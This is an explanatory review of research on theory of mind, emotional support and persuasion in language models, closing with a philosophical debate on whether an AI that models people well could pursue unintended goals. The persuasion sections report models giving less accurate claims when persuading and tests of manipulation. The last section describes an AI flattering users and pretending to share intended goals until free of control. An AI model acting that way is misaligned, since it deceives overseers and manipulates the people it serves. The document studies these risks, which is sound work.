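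The scores on individual story types give little sign that the alteration targeted reasoning about false beliefs. Averaged across the published results for the 14 models, accuracy fell by about a fifth of its original value on both types, from about 41% to 32% on false-belief stories and from about 63% to 50% on the true-belief controls.

The altered models also got worse at copying passages word for word, especially long ones, and most scored lower on MMLU. Wu and colleagues traced this to how the models represent word order. Most current models rotate the numbers that stand for each word by an angle that depends on the word's position, so that comparisons between two words reflect how far apart they are. The altered parameters mostly affected the numbers with the largest activations, which tend to rotate slowly. Changing these parameters also disrupted the models' tendency to direct spare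 attention to the first token, and the attention went to irrelevant words instead. Jamba, which doesn't use these rotations, went from 61.8% to 63.4% after the same procedure.

These side effects are evidence against a dedicated theory-of-mind module, a part of the model that reasons about minds and does little else. A model that can no longer track word order will get Nadia's beliefs wrong, but it will also have trouble copying a passage or answering an exam question. The experiment shows that theory of mind depends on word order, as most reading does, but a more specialised mechanism could still exist elsewhere in the model.

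### Theory of mind and pragmatics in 48 models

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked in *On Emergent Social World Models* whether language models use the same internal mechanisms for theory of mind and pragmatics, which is understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words. If someone stuck in traffic on the way to a wedding says "Great, we'll be early", a listener has to work out that she doesn't believe it. Understanding instructions also requires pragmatics, because instructions usually leave some limits unstated. Brain imaging suggests that people use some of the same regions for theory of mind and pragmatics.

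The researchers tested 48 open-weight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. The models' average scores on the two groups of datasets correlated at 0.68 (approximate 95% interval 0.49 to 0.81). The true uncertainty is greater because more than a quarter of the models are versions of Qwen2.5.

They then tried to predict each model's pragmatics scores from its size, whether it had been fine-tuned, and one other score. The predictions were clearly better when that score measured theory of mind than when it measured general language ability. The language tests were BLiMP, the grammar test, and SNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Something besides grammar and basic comprehension must therefore connect theory of mind with pragmatics.

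General capability could still explain the connection. A model can be excellent at grammar and poor at reasoning, so BLiMP is a weak substitute for a general capability score, and the analysis didn't include mathematics or knowledge scores. The two groups of datasets also resemble each other. For example, spotting a tactless remark counts as theory of mind here and spotting a deceitful one counts as pragmatics, but either task could reasonably go in the other group.

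Tsvilodub and colleagues also found no reliable difference between the models' accuracy in the two areas, and took this as further support for shared mechanisms. This is much weaker evidence, because two unrelated tests of equal difficulty would give the same result.

### Switching off theory-of-mind units in 20 models

For the ablation, Tsvilodub and colleagues improved the localizer a good deal. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories for each condition, modelled on stories from brain-imaging studies, and checked that the selected units also responded to stories left out of the selection. They built four sets of contrasts:

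- LatentBeliefs contrasts false beliefs and unmet desires with outdated pictures, physical descriptions and mechanical events.
- GameBeliefs uses stories about games with money. It asks what a player believes, or how much money the player will have.
- CommunicativeIntent contrasts lies and irony with literal and meaningless remarks.
- MoralIntent contrasts people who knowingly harm someone with people who have an accident.

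The researchers made eight selections from these units, some using a stricter statistical rule or combining several sets. They switched off each selection in 20 models from four families and compared the damage with that from switching off the same number of units that hardly distinguished the stories.

The table gives the estimated fall in accuracy on the log-odds scale, first in total and then after subtracting the fall from control units. If the second number is negative, the control units caused the larger fall.

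| Stories used to select units | Theory of mind | Beyond control | Pragmatics | Beyond control | Basic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eight selections | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| LatentBeliefs | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| CommunicativeIntent | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

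On average, switching off the selected units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than switching off control units did. Both differences are statistically reliable but very small. For a model that starts at 70% on theory of mind, switching off the selected units would lower the score to about 64.5%, compared with about 66% for control units. Most of the drop therefore comes from losing 1% of the units, regardless of which ones.

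The average also depends heavily on GameBeliefs. Without it, the extra damage averaged over the other seven selections is about 0.01 for both abilities. LatentBeliefs has a clear effect, but the selections in which control units did more damage cancel it out. Tsvilodub and colleagues say it is puzzling that CommunicativeIntent had no extra effect, since lies and irony are closest to pragmatics. One possible reason is that the model had to label a remark in this set as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless, so the localizer may have found units that help with choosing a label.

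GameBeliefs asks the belief question and its control about exactly the same story, so differences between stories can't explain which units it selects. But the two questions have different kinds of answers. In one pair, the belief question offers "Nora is trying to cheat him" or "a glitch reduced the offer", while the control offers "1 Euro" or "0 Euro". Some of the selected units may help produce a phrase rather than a number. Removing the selected units also reliably lowered scores on basic language, which fits this explanation better than it fits a specialised social mechanism.

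Averaged over all eight selections, basic language scores showed no reliable fall. Language may still have been damaged, because the estimate comes from only two datasets and its interval, −0.10 to 0.35, easily includes a fall as large as the one in theory of mind. The damage to pragmatics was also not reliably greater than the damage to basic language. The results support some overlap between theory of mind and pragmatics, but they don't show that the overlap is specifically social.

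### Keeping track of boxes, drinks and beliefs

Another test in the same study helps clarify what the shared units do. The researchers again switched off units, this time while giving 13 of the models two general-reasoning tasks. In the entity-tracking task, the model reads what is in each of several numbered boxes and then must name the contents of one. The other task consisted of verbal and story analogies, such as choosing the word that relates to "bird" as "jacket" relates to "clothing".

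For most selections of units, including GameBeliefs and LatentBeliefs, the damage was largest on entity tracking, so units chosen because they respond to beliefs mattered at least as much for remembering what was in a box. The damage to analogical reasoning was smaller or less consistent, so the units don't seem to support every kind of reasoning equally. Tsvilodub and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, but it suggests that theory of mind, pragmatics and entity tracking all need a way to keep track of what goes with what.

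Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, found what looks like a mechanism for tracking characters' beliefs in Llama 3 70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, object and drink a kind of label marking it as first or second, and stores these labels together at the word for the drink. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model matches the labels for Carla and the cup, identifies the second drink as the answer, and then retrieves the word "coffee".

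To test this, the researchers copied activations from another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. If the model had already retrieved the drink, its answer would have changed to "tea". Copying from layers 34 to 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. At those layers, the activations represented something like "the first drink", not the word itself. Copying from about layer 56 onwards changed the answer to "tea".

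This kind of lookup would work equally well for tracking the contents of boxes. But Prakash and colleagues found one step that seems closer to theory of mind. When the story states that one character can see what another is doing, the model stores an extra label and uses it to look up what the watched character did. A model could therefore be excellent at general lookup and still get beliefs wrong because this extra step failed.

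*Mechanist* (2026) describes "belief heads", components that help a model report what the text says someone believes. During the training of Pythia 1B, masking these heads had a larger effect as the ability grew. This is good evidence that the model uses them to report beliefs, but it might also use them to retrieve other facts about a person, such as where they live. To show that the heads are specialised for beliefs, researchers would have to mask them during similar tasks that don't involve beliefs.

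### Evidence for partial specialisation

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for separate mental-state reasoning machinery in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem is paired with a similar one that has a different answer. For example, Ali feels joyful if he has just won a competition and sad if he has just lost.

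Han and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying how much its activation differed between a problem and its twin by how strongly the answer depended on that neuron. A localizer uses only the difference in activation, so it can select many units that have no influence on the answer. The researchers then took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, gave the model a problem from a different task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the values from that problem's twin.

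| Neurons selected for | Fall on other tasks in the same area (points) | Fall on tasks in other areas (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The double dissociation is convincing for formal reasoning and language. The social results follow the same pattern, but they are the weakest of the four and not statistically significant. Neurons selected for other areas also lowered social scores by 3.7 points, nearly half as much as the social neurons did.

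Even the 7.9 points overstate how much social ability these neurons hold, because replacing a neuron's value with one from the twin problem pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5 32B, replacing the values lowered scores on other social tasks by 5.6 points, while setting the same neurons to zero lowered them by 1.5. Most of what the model needs for social tasks must be elsewhere or exist in several copies.

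The social tasks are varied, which could hide a more specialised mechanism. They include guessing emotions, judging whether an act is moral and working out who is whose boss. Only one is about beliefs, and it includes no false ones. Ali sees a candle inside or outside the bakery, and the task is to decide whether he believes or doubts that it is in the bakery. If reasoning about beliefs and judging morals use different neurons, averaging over both would make each look less specialised than it is.

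Whether a model seems to have separable abilities can also depend on how researchers measure the damage from removing parts of it. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested Command A+, a model that sends each token to 8 of 128 subnetworks called experts. They chose six groups of experts in advance, three for languages and three for mathematics, code and general reasoning. A group counted as a module if removing it did more damage than removing random experts and harmed its own area at least three times as much as any other. Only the Arabic group passed reliably. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy by 16 points on mathematics and 11 on general questions, although the group had looked fairly separate when the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to correct solutions. The study did not test a group for social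 reasoning, but a theory-of-mind module would need to pass the same kind of checks.

The best-supported view is that theory of mind in these models uses the same mechanisms for keeping track of information as other abilities do, and may also involve some specialised steps. Wu and colleagues' side effects and the entity-tracking results both support shared mechanisms, while Han and colleagues give weaker evidence for specialisation. Jamaa and colleagues' null result fits almost any view, because their localizer may have missed the relevant units. No study here found a reliable double dissociation between theory of mind and general reasoning. The models in the theory-of-mind experiments all date from early 2025 or before, since outside researchers can alter only models whose weights are public and tend to choose well-known ones. These abilities may be organised differently in stronger models.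 In Han and colleagues' study, GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, had separate neurons for language but no clear division between social, physical and formal reasoning.

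## Emotional support and persuasion compared with general capability

To comfort or persuade people, a model has to write something that affects them in the right way. Success at this seems to track general capability less closely than scores on theory-of-mind questions do, but this is partly because of how developers train models to talk and how researchers score the results.

### Supportive replies and the Intelligence Index

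*HEART* (2026) is a benchmark of 300 conversations between a supporter and a person distressed by troubles such as grief, money or academic pressure. In 20 of them, the distressed person is hostile or resists help. Each conversation stops just before the supporter's next turn. Human contributors and language models wrote that turn in one to three sentences, and judges compared the replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. Human judges chose the reply that seemed more natural and empathic, while language-model judges used a list of five qualities, including attunement, which means responding to the particular details and feelings in what the person said. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings, as in SocialGym.

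They then compared 15 models' ratings with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general capability score. The correlation was 0.70, with an approximate 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.89. The rank correlation is 0.73, the same as the median between two benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection. Supportive writing therefore tracks general capability about as well as an ordinary benchmark does, but with some large exceptions:

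| Model | Intelligence Index | HEART rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 1612 |
| o3 | 65 | 1588 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 65 | 1471 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 1478 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 1539 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 1385 |

GPT-4.1 mini is 18 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on the index but 61 points ahead on HEART, so its reply should beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's about 59% of the time. o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have the same index score, but o3's reply should beat Gemini 3 Pro Preview's about 66% of the time.

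The largest exceptions are Google's models. The correlation rises to about 0.9 without the three Gemini models and falls to about 0.4 without the three Llama models, which are among the least capable. Both figures are original calculations from the published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest quality was attunement, which could mean that it misread people, or that it understood them and still wrote generic comfort.

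A high rating also doesn't show that a reply would help, because none of the judges was the person in distress. They could judge only how supportive a reply sounded. When the language-model judges disagreed with the human judges, the models tended to favour warm, generic replies.

Specialised training may also make a difference. Polaris 4.0, a model for health-care conversations, came second, just behind GPT-5. But it has no Intelligence Index score in the study, and several of the researchers work for its maker, Hippocratic AI.

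### Recognising emotions and responding to them

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on recognising emotions and responding to them. Its benchmark, FACET, has 480 items in Chinese and English, of which 300 have fixed answers. In one, 18-year-old Lucy comes home just as her brother accidentally shows his classmates a video of her at age ten, performing a "princess show" in a bedsheet. The model has to predict how she feels, and the expected answer is shame or embarrassment. Other questions are about hidden emotions, awkward social situations and the severity of a suicide risk.

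In the open-ended items, the model replies to someone describing a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also one of the nine models tested, compared the replies in pairs. The table gives each model's average on the fixed-answer questions and its Elo rating for dialogue, with its rank among the nine.

| Model | Questions, Chinese | Dialogue, Chinese | Questions, English | Dialogue, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
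| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% (1st) | 1088 (3rd) | 57.4% (1st) | 1041 (7th) |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% (2nd) | 825 (9th) | 53.8% (2nd) | 949 (8th) |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% (6th) | 1252 (1st) | 49.7% (4th) | 1080 (5th) |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% (7th) | 1214 (2nd) | 46.9% (6th) | 1263 (1st) |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between performance on the questions and performance in the dialogue is about −0.3 in both languages (another original calculation). With so few models, the interval runs from about −0.80 to 0.45, so the true correlation could be moderately positive. The contrast between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 is much clearer. GPT-5 scores 66 on the Intelligence Index and Kimi K2 scores 48, but Kimi K2 won nearly 99% of their English comparisons, excluding draws.

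GPT-5's replies suggest that this apparent dissociation between understanding feelings and responding to them may simply reflect how the model was trained to reply. In one item, a woman takes the day off for her wedding anniversary and prepares a candlelit dinner. Her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered a colleague's wife's birthday. Doubao's reply addressed that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the woman's feelings and then offered communication frameworks and a list of options, a habit that Lv and colleagues call "solution-output mode". A model could understand her perfectly and still reply like this if its developer had trained it to give structured, practical help.

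GPT-5's ratings on individual qualities partly support this. In English, it came last for natural expression and for matching the user's emotional tone, but second for helping people manage their emotions, where practical next steps count. But in Chinese, it came last or second to last on all five qualities.

GPT-5 was also good at judging other models' replies. To choose a judge, Lv and colleagues had seven models compare replies that psychologists had already assessed. GPT-5 agreed with the psychologists most, scoring 0.665 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.641 and Kimi K2 0.606. The researchers chose Gemini because it was more consistent across the five qualities and closer to the psychologists on naturalness. The candidates had detailed criteria and examples, so GPT-5 might not apply the same standards unprompted. But it could tell good support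 from bad when given the criteria, so a lack of understanding is less likely to explain its poor replies.

The scoring also penalises the way GPT-5 tends to write. The criteria favour open-ended questions and natural conversation over lists, and an English reply of more than 300 words needs an extra margin to win. These standards are sensible for counselling, but a model can fail them because of length and layout alone.

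GPT-5 ranked first on HEART, ahead of Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. HEART limited every reply to three sentences, which leaves little room for a list of options. This limit may not explain the whole reversal from FACET, because the two benchmarks also use different conversations and judges. Rerunning FACET with the same limit would show how much of GPT-5's low rating there comes from format.

Lv and colleagues attribute the differences largely to post-training, especially training on people's preferences between answers, which they suspect rewards formulaic sympathy. They didn't compare versions of one model with different post-training, so this remains an inference. Persuasion researchers have made that comparison.

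### Model size and persuasive messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) measured how persuasiveness changes with model size. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues, such as affirmative action and veterans' health care. Then 25,982 adults read a message by a model, a message by a person or no message, and said how much they agreed with a policy. The researchers measured a message's effect as the difference in agreement between people who read it and people who read no message. They fine-tuned all the open-weight base models in the same way so that differences in post-training wouldn't hide the effect of size.

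The fitted relation between a model's size and its effect in percentage points was approximately

$$\text{effect} = 5.77 + 1.26\,\ln\!\left(\frac{N}{37.9}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. Growing from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and gaining the next 2.9 points takes another 630 billion. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B.

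The researchers also looked into why larger models did better. Message length, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language didn't reliably predict persuasiveness. The only feature they checked that did was whether a message was readable, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they controlled for this, model size no longer had a reliable effect. They hadn't planned this analysis, but the result fits the flattening curve, because the strongest models already had perfect scores on this measure. General capability seems to have helped models until they could write a coherent argument for the assigned side, and not much after that.

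### Post-training and persuasion in conversation

Social skill should matter more in conversation than in a single message, which can't adapt to its reader. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. People rated their agreement with a political position before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

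Across all the models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain in persuasion of 1.59 percentage points. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers post-trained identically, but only 0.32 points among those post-trained by their developers. The interval for the latter ran from −1.18 to 1.85, so scale did not reliably predict which of those models was more persuasive.

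Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The researchers treated them as equal in scale, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison. On the study's overall trend, a gain that large would take about 160 times as much compute. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. But OpenAI may have improved the model's knowledge and reasoning at the same time, so social skill may not explain the whole gap.

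The researchers also trained for persuasion directly. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. A Llama model then generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the GPT-4o copy selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

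In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg describes this as showing that very small models can match massive proprietary ones after fine-tuning. That description is generous, because a much larger model chose the Llama model's replies. Training the Llama models themselves to imitate successful conversations added 0.26 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The experiment does show that a system can become more persuasive without getting better at general tasks, but it doesn't show a small model persuading well on its own.

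Accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older one. When the researchers told the newer version to argue with facts and evidence, the most persuasive of the eight strategies they tried, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Choosing the most persuasive of several replies also lowered the Llama models' accuracy, but only by about 2 points.

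The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. In one condition, the researchers told the largest Llama model to make things up, and it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. The false claims more likely arose because models make more mistakes when they try to produce a lot of facts quickly.

### Persuading without modelling the reader

Suppose a chatbot is arguing for a new hospital to someone who worries only about traffic. A chatbot that understood this could explain the parking plan. Another could list 25 facts about waiting times, jobs, costs and parking, one of which would address the worry by chance. Both might change the person's mind by the same amount, but only the first needed to work out what the person was thinking.

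The second approach seems to explain much of the success in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. Personalisation helped much less. Giving some models the listener's starting opinion and reasons, and training others on details such as age and party, added only 0.43 points on average. Models without this extra information could still learn about people from what they wrote, so the small gain doesn't mean that understanding the listener is useless.

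Other experiments support the same conclusion. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers told them not to use facts. But telling a model not to use facts may make it worse at conversation in general, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the facts.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of volume more directly. They compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the models still moved opinion 4.6 points further. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly.

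The researchers then had 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and held some models to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Unrestricted models still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the restricted ones only tied them. The models' advantage therefore depended on how much they could write and how fast. The restriction changed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

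A model held to the same length and speed as champion debaters still ties with them, so volume doesn't fully explain its persuasiveness. It could be choosing good arguments, responding well to the listener or both. The coached debaters made 54% more checkable claims than before but did not become reliably more persuasive. This isn't strong evidence against the role of information, because the increase was only about 1.6 claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the expected gain is about half a point, which the study was too imprecise to detect.

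*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) gives better evidence that more information doesn't always help. The study tested seven models on 19,145 people, using the issues of the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the second of its two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

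Instructions to rely on information raised Claude's persuasive effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5's change is larger than the gap between Claude and Grok, even though the instructions couldn't have altered how well GPT-5 can model people. A ranking by persuasiveness can therefore depend more on the prompt than on the model.

Chen and colleagues also rated the conversations for ten strategies. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest positive relation to how far people changed their minds, while citing sources and figures had no clear relation. It is unclear whether these suggestions persuade people, because a model may suggest a petition mainly to people who are already changing their minds. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more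 persuasive. This may be true over time, but the most persuasive of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored slightly below GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the Intelligence Index in HEART's comparison.

### Persuasion tests on the latest models

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* compares persuasion with general capability directly and includes much newer models, such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its nine automated tests use language models or other programs in place of human listeners and judges. In one test, the model writes a persuasive argument, and in another it plays a con artist asking for donations. Eight of the tests gave reliable scores, but their persuasiveness rankings of the 15 models were only weakly correlated (0.25 on average).

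Most tests of honest argument tracked general capability, but two of the three manipulation tests did not. Manipulation could need a separate skill, but the more capable models also often refuse these tasks, and a refusal scores zero, so a low score can reflect their training rather than their ability. Refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter, which leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

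One of the tests, MakeMeSay, comes closer to testing theory of mind than most persuasion experiments do. The model has to get its listener to say a secret word without the listener noticing the attempt, so it needs to anticipate both what the listener will say and what would make the listener suspicious. But the listener is another language model, and a trick that works on a language model may not work on a person.

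Human experiments have a different limitation because the participants have agreed to talk. Outside a study, a persuader first has to get people's attention and perhaps build a relationship with them. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) counts both as part of persuasion and argues that researchers understand models' persuasive abilities much less well than their mathematics or cybersecurity skills. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the large effects in studies have not carried over to the real world. If so, persuasion experiments may leave out the parts of the task that depend most on understanding people.

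## The argument that an AI could model people well and still misread its goals

Some arguments about the dangers of AI describe a machine that can talk people into almost anything, yet carries out their instructions in a way that none of them wanted. Such a machine seems to have excellent theory of mind but fail to understand what people mean. If these two abilities tend to improve together, the description looks incoherent. Whether it is depends on why the machine does the wrong thing.

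### Skill at manipulation and goals fulfilled in the wrong way

Both halves of the description come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom expects that a machine more intelligent than people would soon acquire "cognitive superpowers". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), the first of five essays on the book by James Fodor, lists these as intelligence amplification, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

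The other half of the argument is Bostrom's collection of goals that go wrong. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to his book, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and alters their facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of giving them a reason to smile. Bostrom calls this perverse instantiation, meaning that the AI satisfies the request in a destructive way that nobody foresaw. In his best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into paperclips.

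The obvious objection is that an AI able to manipulate people must already know what they mean. A con artist who talks a widow into lending him her savings knows that she expects the money back. An AI with the same skill should know that someone who asks it to make people smile wants them to be happy. In 2012, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called this tension the "singularity paradox", writing that superintelligent machines "are feared to be too dumb to possess common sense" (quoted in Müller and Cannon, *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, 2021). Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence* makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's examples, arguing that any person could see that the literal readings are absurd, so a machine that surpasses people at nearly every kind of thinking should see it too.

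The objection assumes that manipulating people requires understanding them. Persuasion experiments only partly support this, since post-training and a large supply of facts can make a model more persuasive without improving its understanding of the listener. But Bostrom's machine has to outmanoeuvre people who are trying to stop it, and facts alone would hardly be enough for that.

### Whether the argument relies on two kinds of intelligence

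Müller and Cannon claim that the standard argument for existential risk from AI relies on faulty logic. They reconstruct it with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Together these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity.

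Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think the argument is invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between them. In the premise about control, it means general intelligence, the whole range of human mental abilities and more, while in the orthogonality thesis it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. A chess program has superhuman instrumental intelligence, but it has no information about anything beyond the board and threatens nobody. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account facts outside the game, such as that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon call this moving between frames, where a frame is whatever counts as relevant to the problem. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way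 to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide that the battle isn't worth winning.

Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine that can change frames like the general would stop short of asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. They imagine a much stronger version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. They find it arbitrary to expect, as believers in the risk argument do, that it would think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They still think a capable machine with purely instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

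Fodor independently reached a similar conclusion, using three meanings of intelligence instead of two. He argues that social manipulation and the other superpowers are plausible only for a machine with nearly all human cognitive abilities, while an absurd goal such as making paperclips is plausible only for one with the narrower skills of prediction and planning. A machine that could write poetry, ponder moral dilemmas and examine its own desires would be very unlikely to keep such a goal.

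A commenter on *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* points out that some people have had great social skill and a talent for moral philosophy, but desires that were terrible for everyone else. Broad ability evidently doesn't guarantee good aims, although few people have had aims as strange as making paperclips.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental until someone gives a clear example of one.

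Müller and Cannon listed four ways in which a superintelligent AI might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, never do so despite being able to, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the result. Häggström argues that it would be able to reflect, because a superintelligence can by definition do any thinking that people can. He also rejects the idea that it would revise its goal and then not act on the new one, because in AI theory a system's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake.

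His main argument is about revision. Suppose a paperclip-making AI wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for deciding which goal is better, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will therefore switch only if

$$E[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{switch}] > E[\text{paperclips} \mid \text{keep}]$$

where *E* is the expected number. An AI that stops trying to make paperclips will normally make fewer, so it keeps its goal.

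Häggström describes one situation in which a paperclip-making AI would switch goals. A more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to smash it and every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor promises to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the captive obeys. The captive rewrites its goal only because switching now produces more paperclips.

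He answers the complaint about arbitrary lines by separating two senses in which a thought can be accessible. The Go machine can consider whether killing all humans has negative utility, but it may not conclude that it does. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If utility means winning at Go, killing everyone has zero utility as long as it doesn't change the number of wins, so the machine would be right not to conclude that it is negative.

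"Negative utility" could also mean something independent of the machine's goal, such as more suffering than pleasure in the world. Häggström expects the machine to agree that killing everyone would be bad in that sense and carry on anyway, because its goal is about Go. Its behaviour would change only if three disputed philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

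Häggström admits that if the Tall Order holds, most of his reasoning fails, including the assumption that an AI could have a stable goal of making paperclips. Even then, humanity might not be safe, because if pleasure were all that mattered, morality might require the AI to replace people with matter arranged to feel more of it. He also raises a possible middle case, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong, in which reflection leads AIs to one of several final goals and developers have to start them off in the right region. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but can't rule it out, so he concludes that the risk is smaller than it would otherwise be but still well above zero. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years at around 10%.

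The reply works well for a machine that judges every option by one fixed goal, but it is less clear how well it applies to other designs. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes a robot built from a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house. The robot doesn't search for strange new ways to make the house tidy or try to protect its goal from change. Grace guessed that the systems of 2022 were closer to this robot than to Häggström's paperclip maker.

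### Misunderstanding an instruction and not adopting it

Häggström and his opponents disagree about whether a machine that understood ethics would change its goals. This is different from whether it would understand its instructions, and the original objection about manipulation runs the two together. Three claims need to be kept apart:

- The AI models people well.
- The AI misunderstands what people asked it to do.
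- The AI understands what people asked it to do but aims at something else.

An AI can model people well and still misunderstand its instructions only if its social modelling outpaces its context-sensitive goal understanding, the ability to grasp what a person means by an instruction, including unstated limits. This dissociation isn't necessary for an AI that understands both people and instructions but pursues a different goal.

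Bostrom's argument is of the second kind. *Superintelligence 12* considers the objection that such a clever AI would know what people meant. It replies that the AI does know, but its goal is to make them smile, not to do what they meant. The singularity paradox therefore does not apply to his argument. Similarly, an accountant who exploits a tax loophole usually understands what the legislators intended, and may have used that understanding to find the loophole.

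An AI that models people well could end up with the wrong goals even if nobody wrote a bad goal into it. Developers mostly train models by rewarding behaviour, and the reward may not match what they want. A model rewarded for answers that people like could learn to flatter them, and good theory of mind would help it do so. Grace describes a worse case, in which a system understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own. It would have to understand the intended goals very well to keep up the pretence. Even a perfect correlation between theory of mind and general capability wouldn't count against this possibility, and more capable models would be better at pretending.

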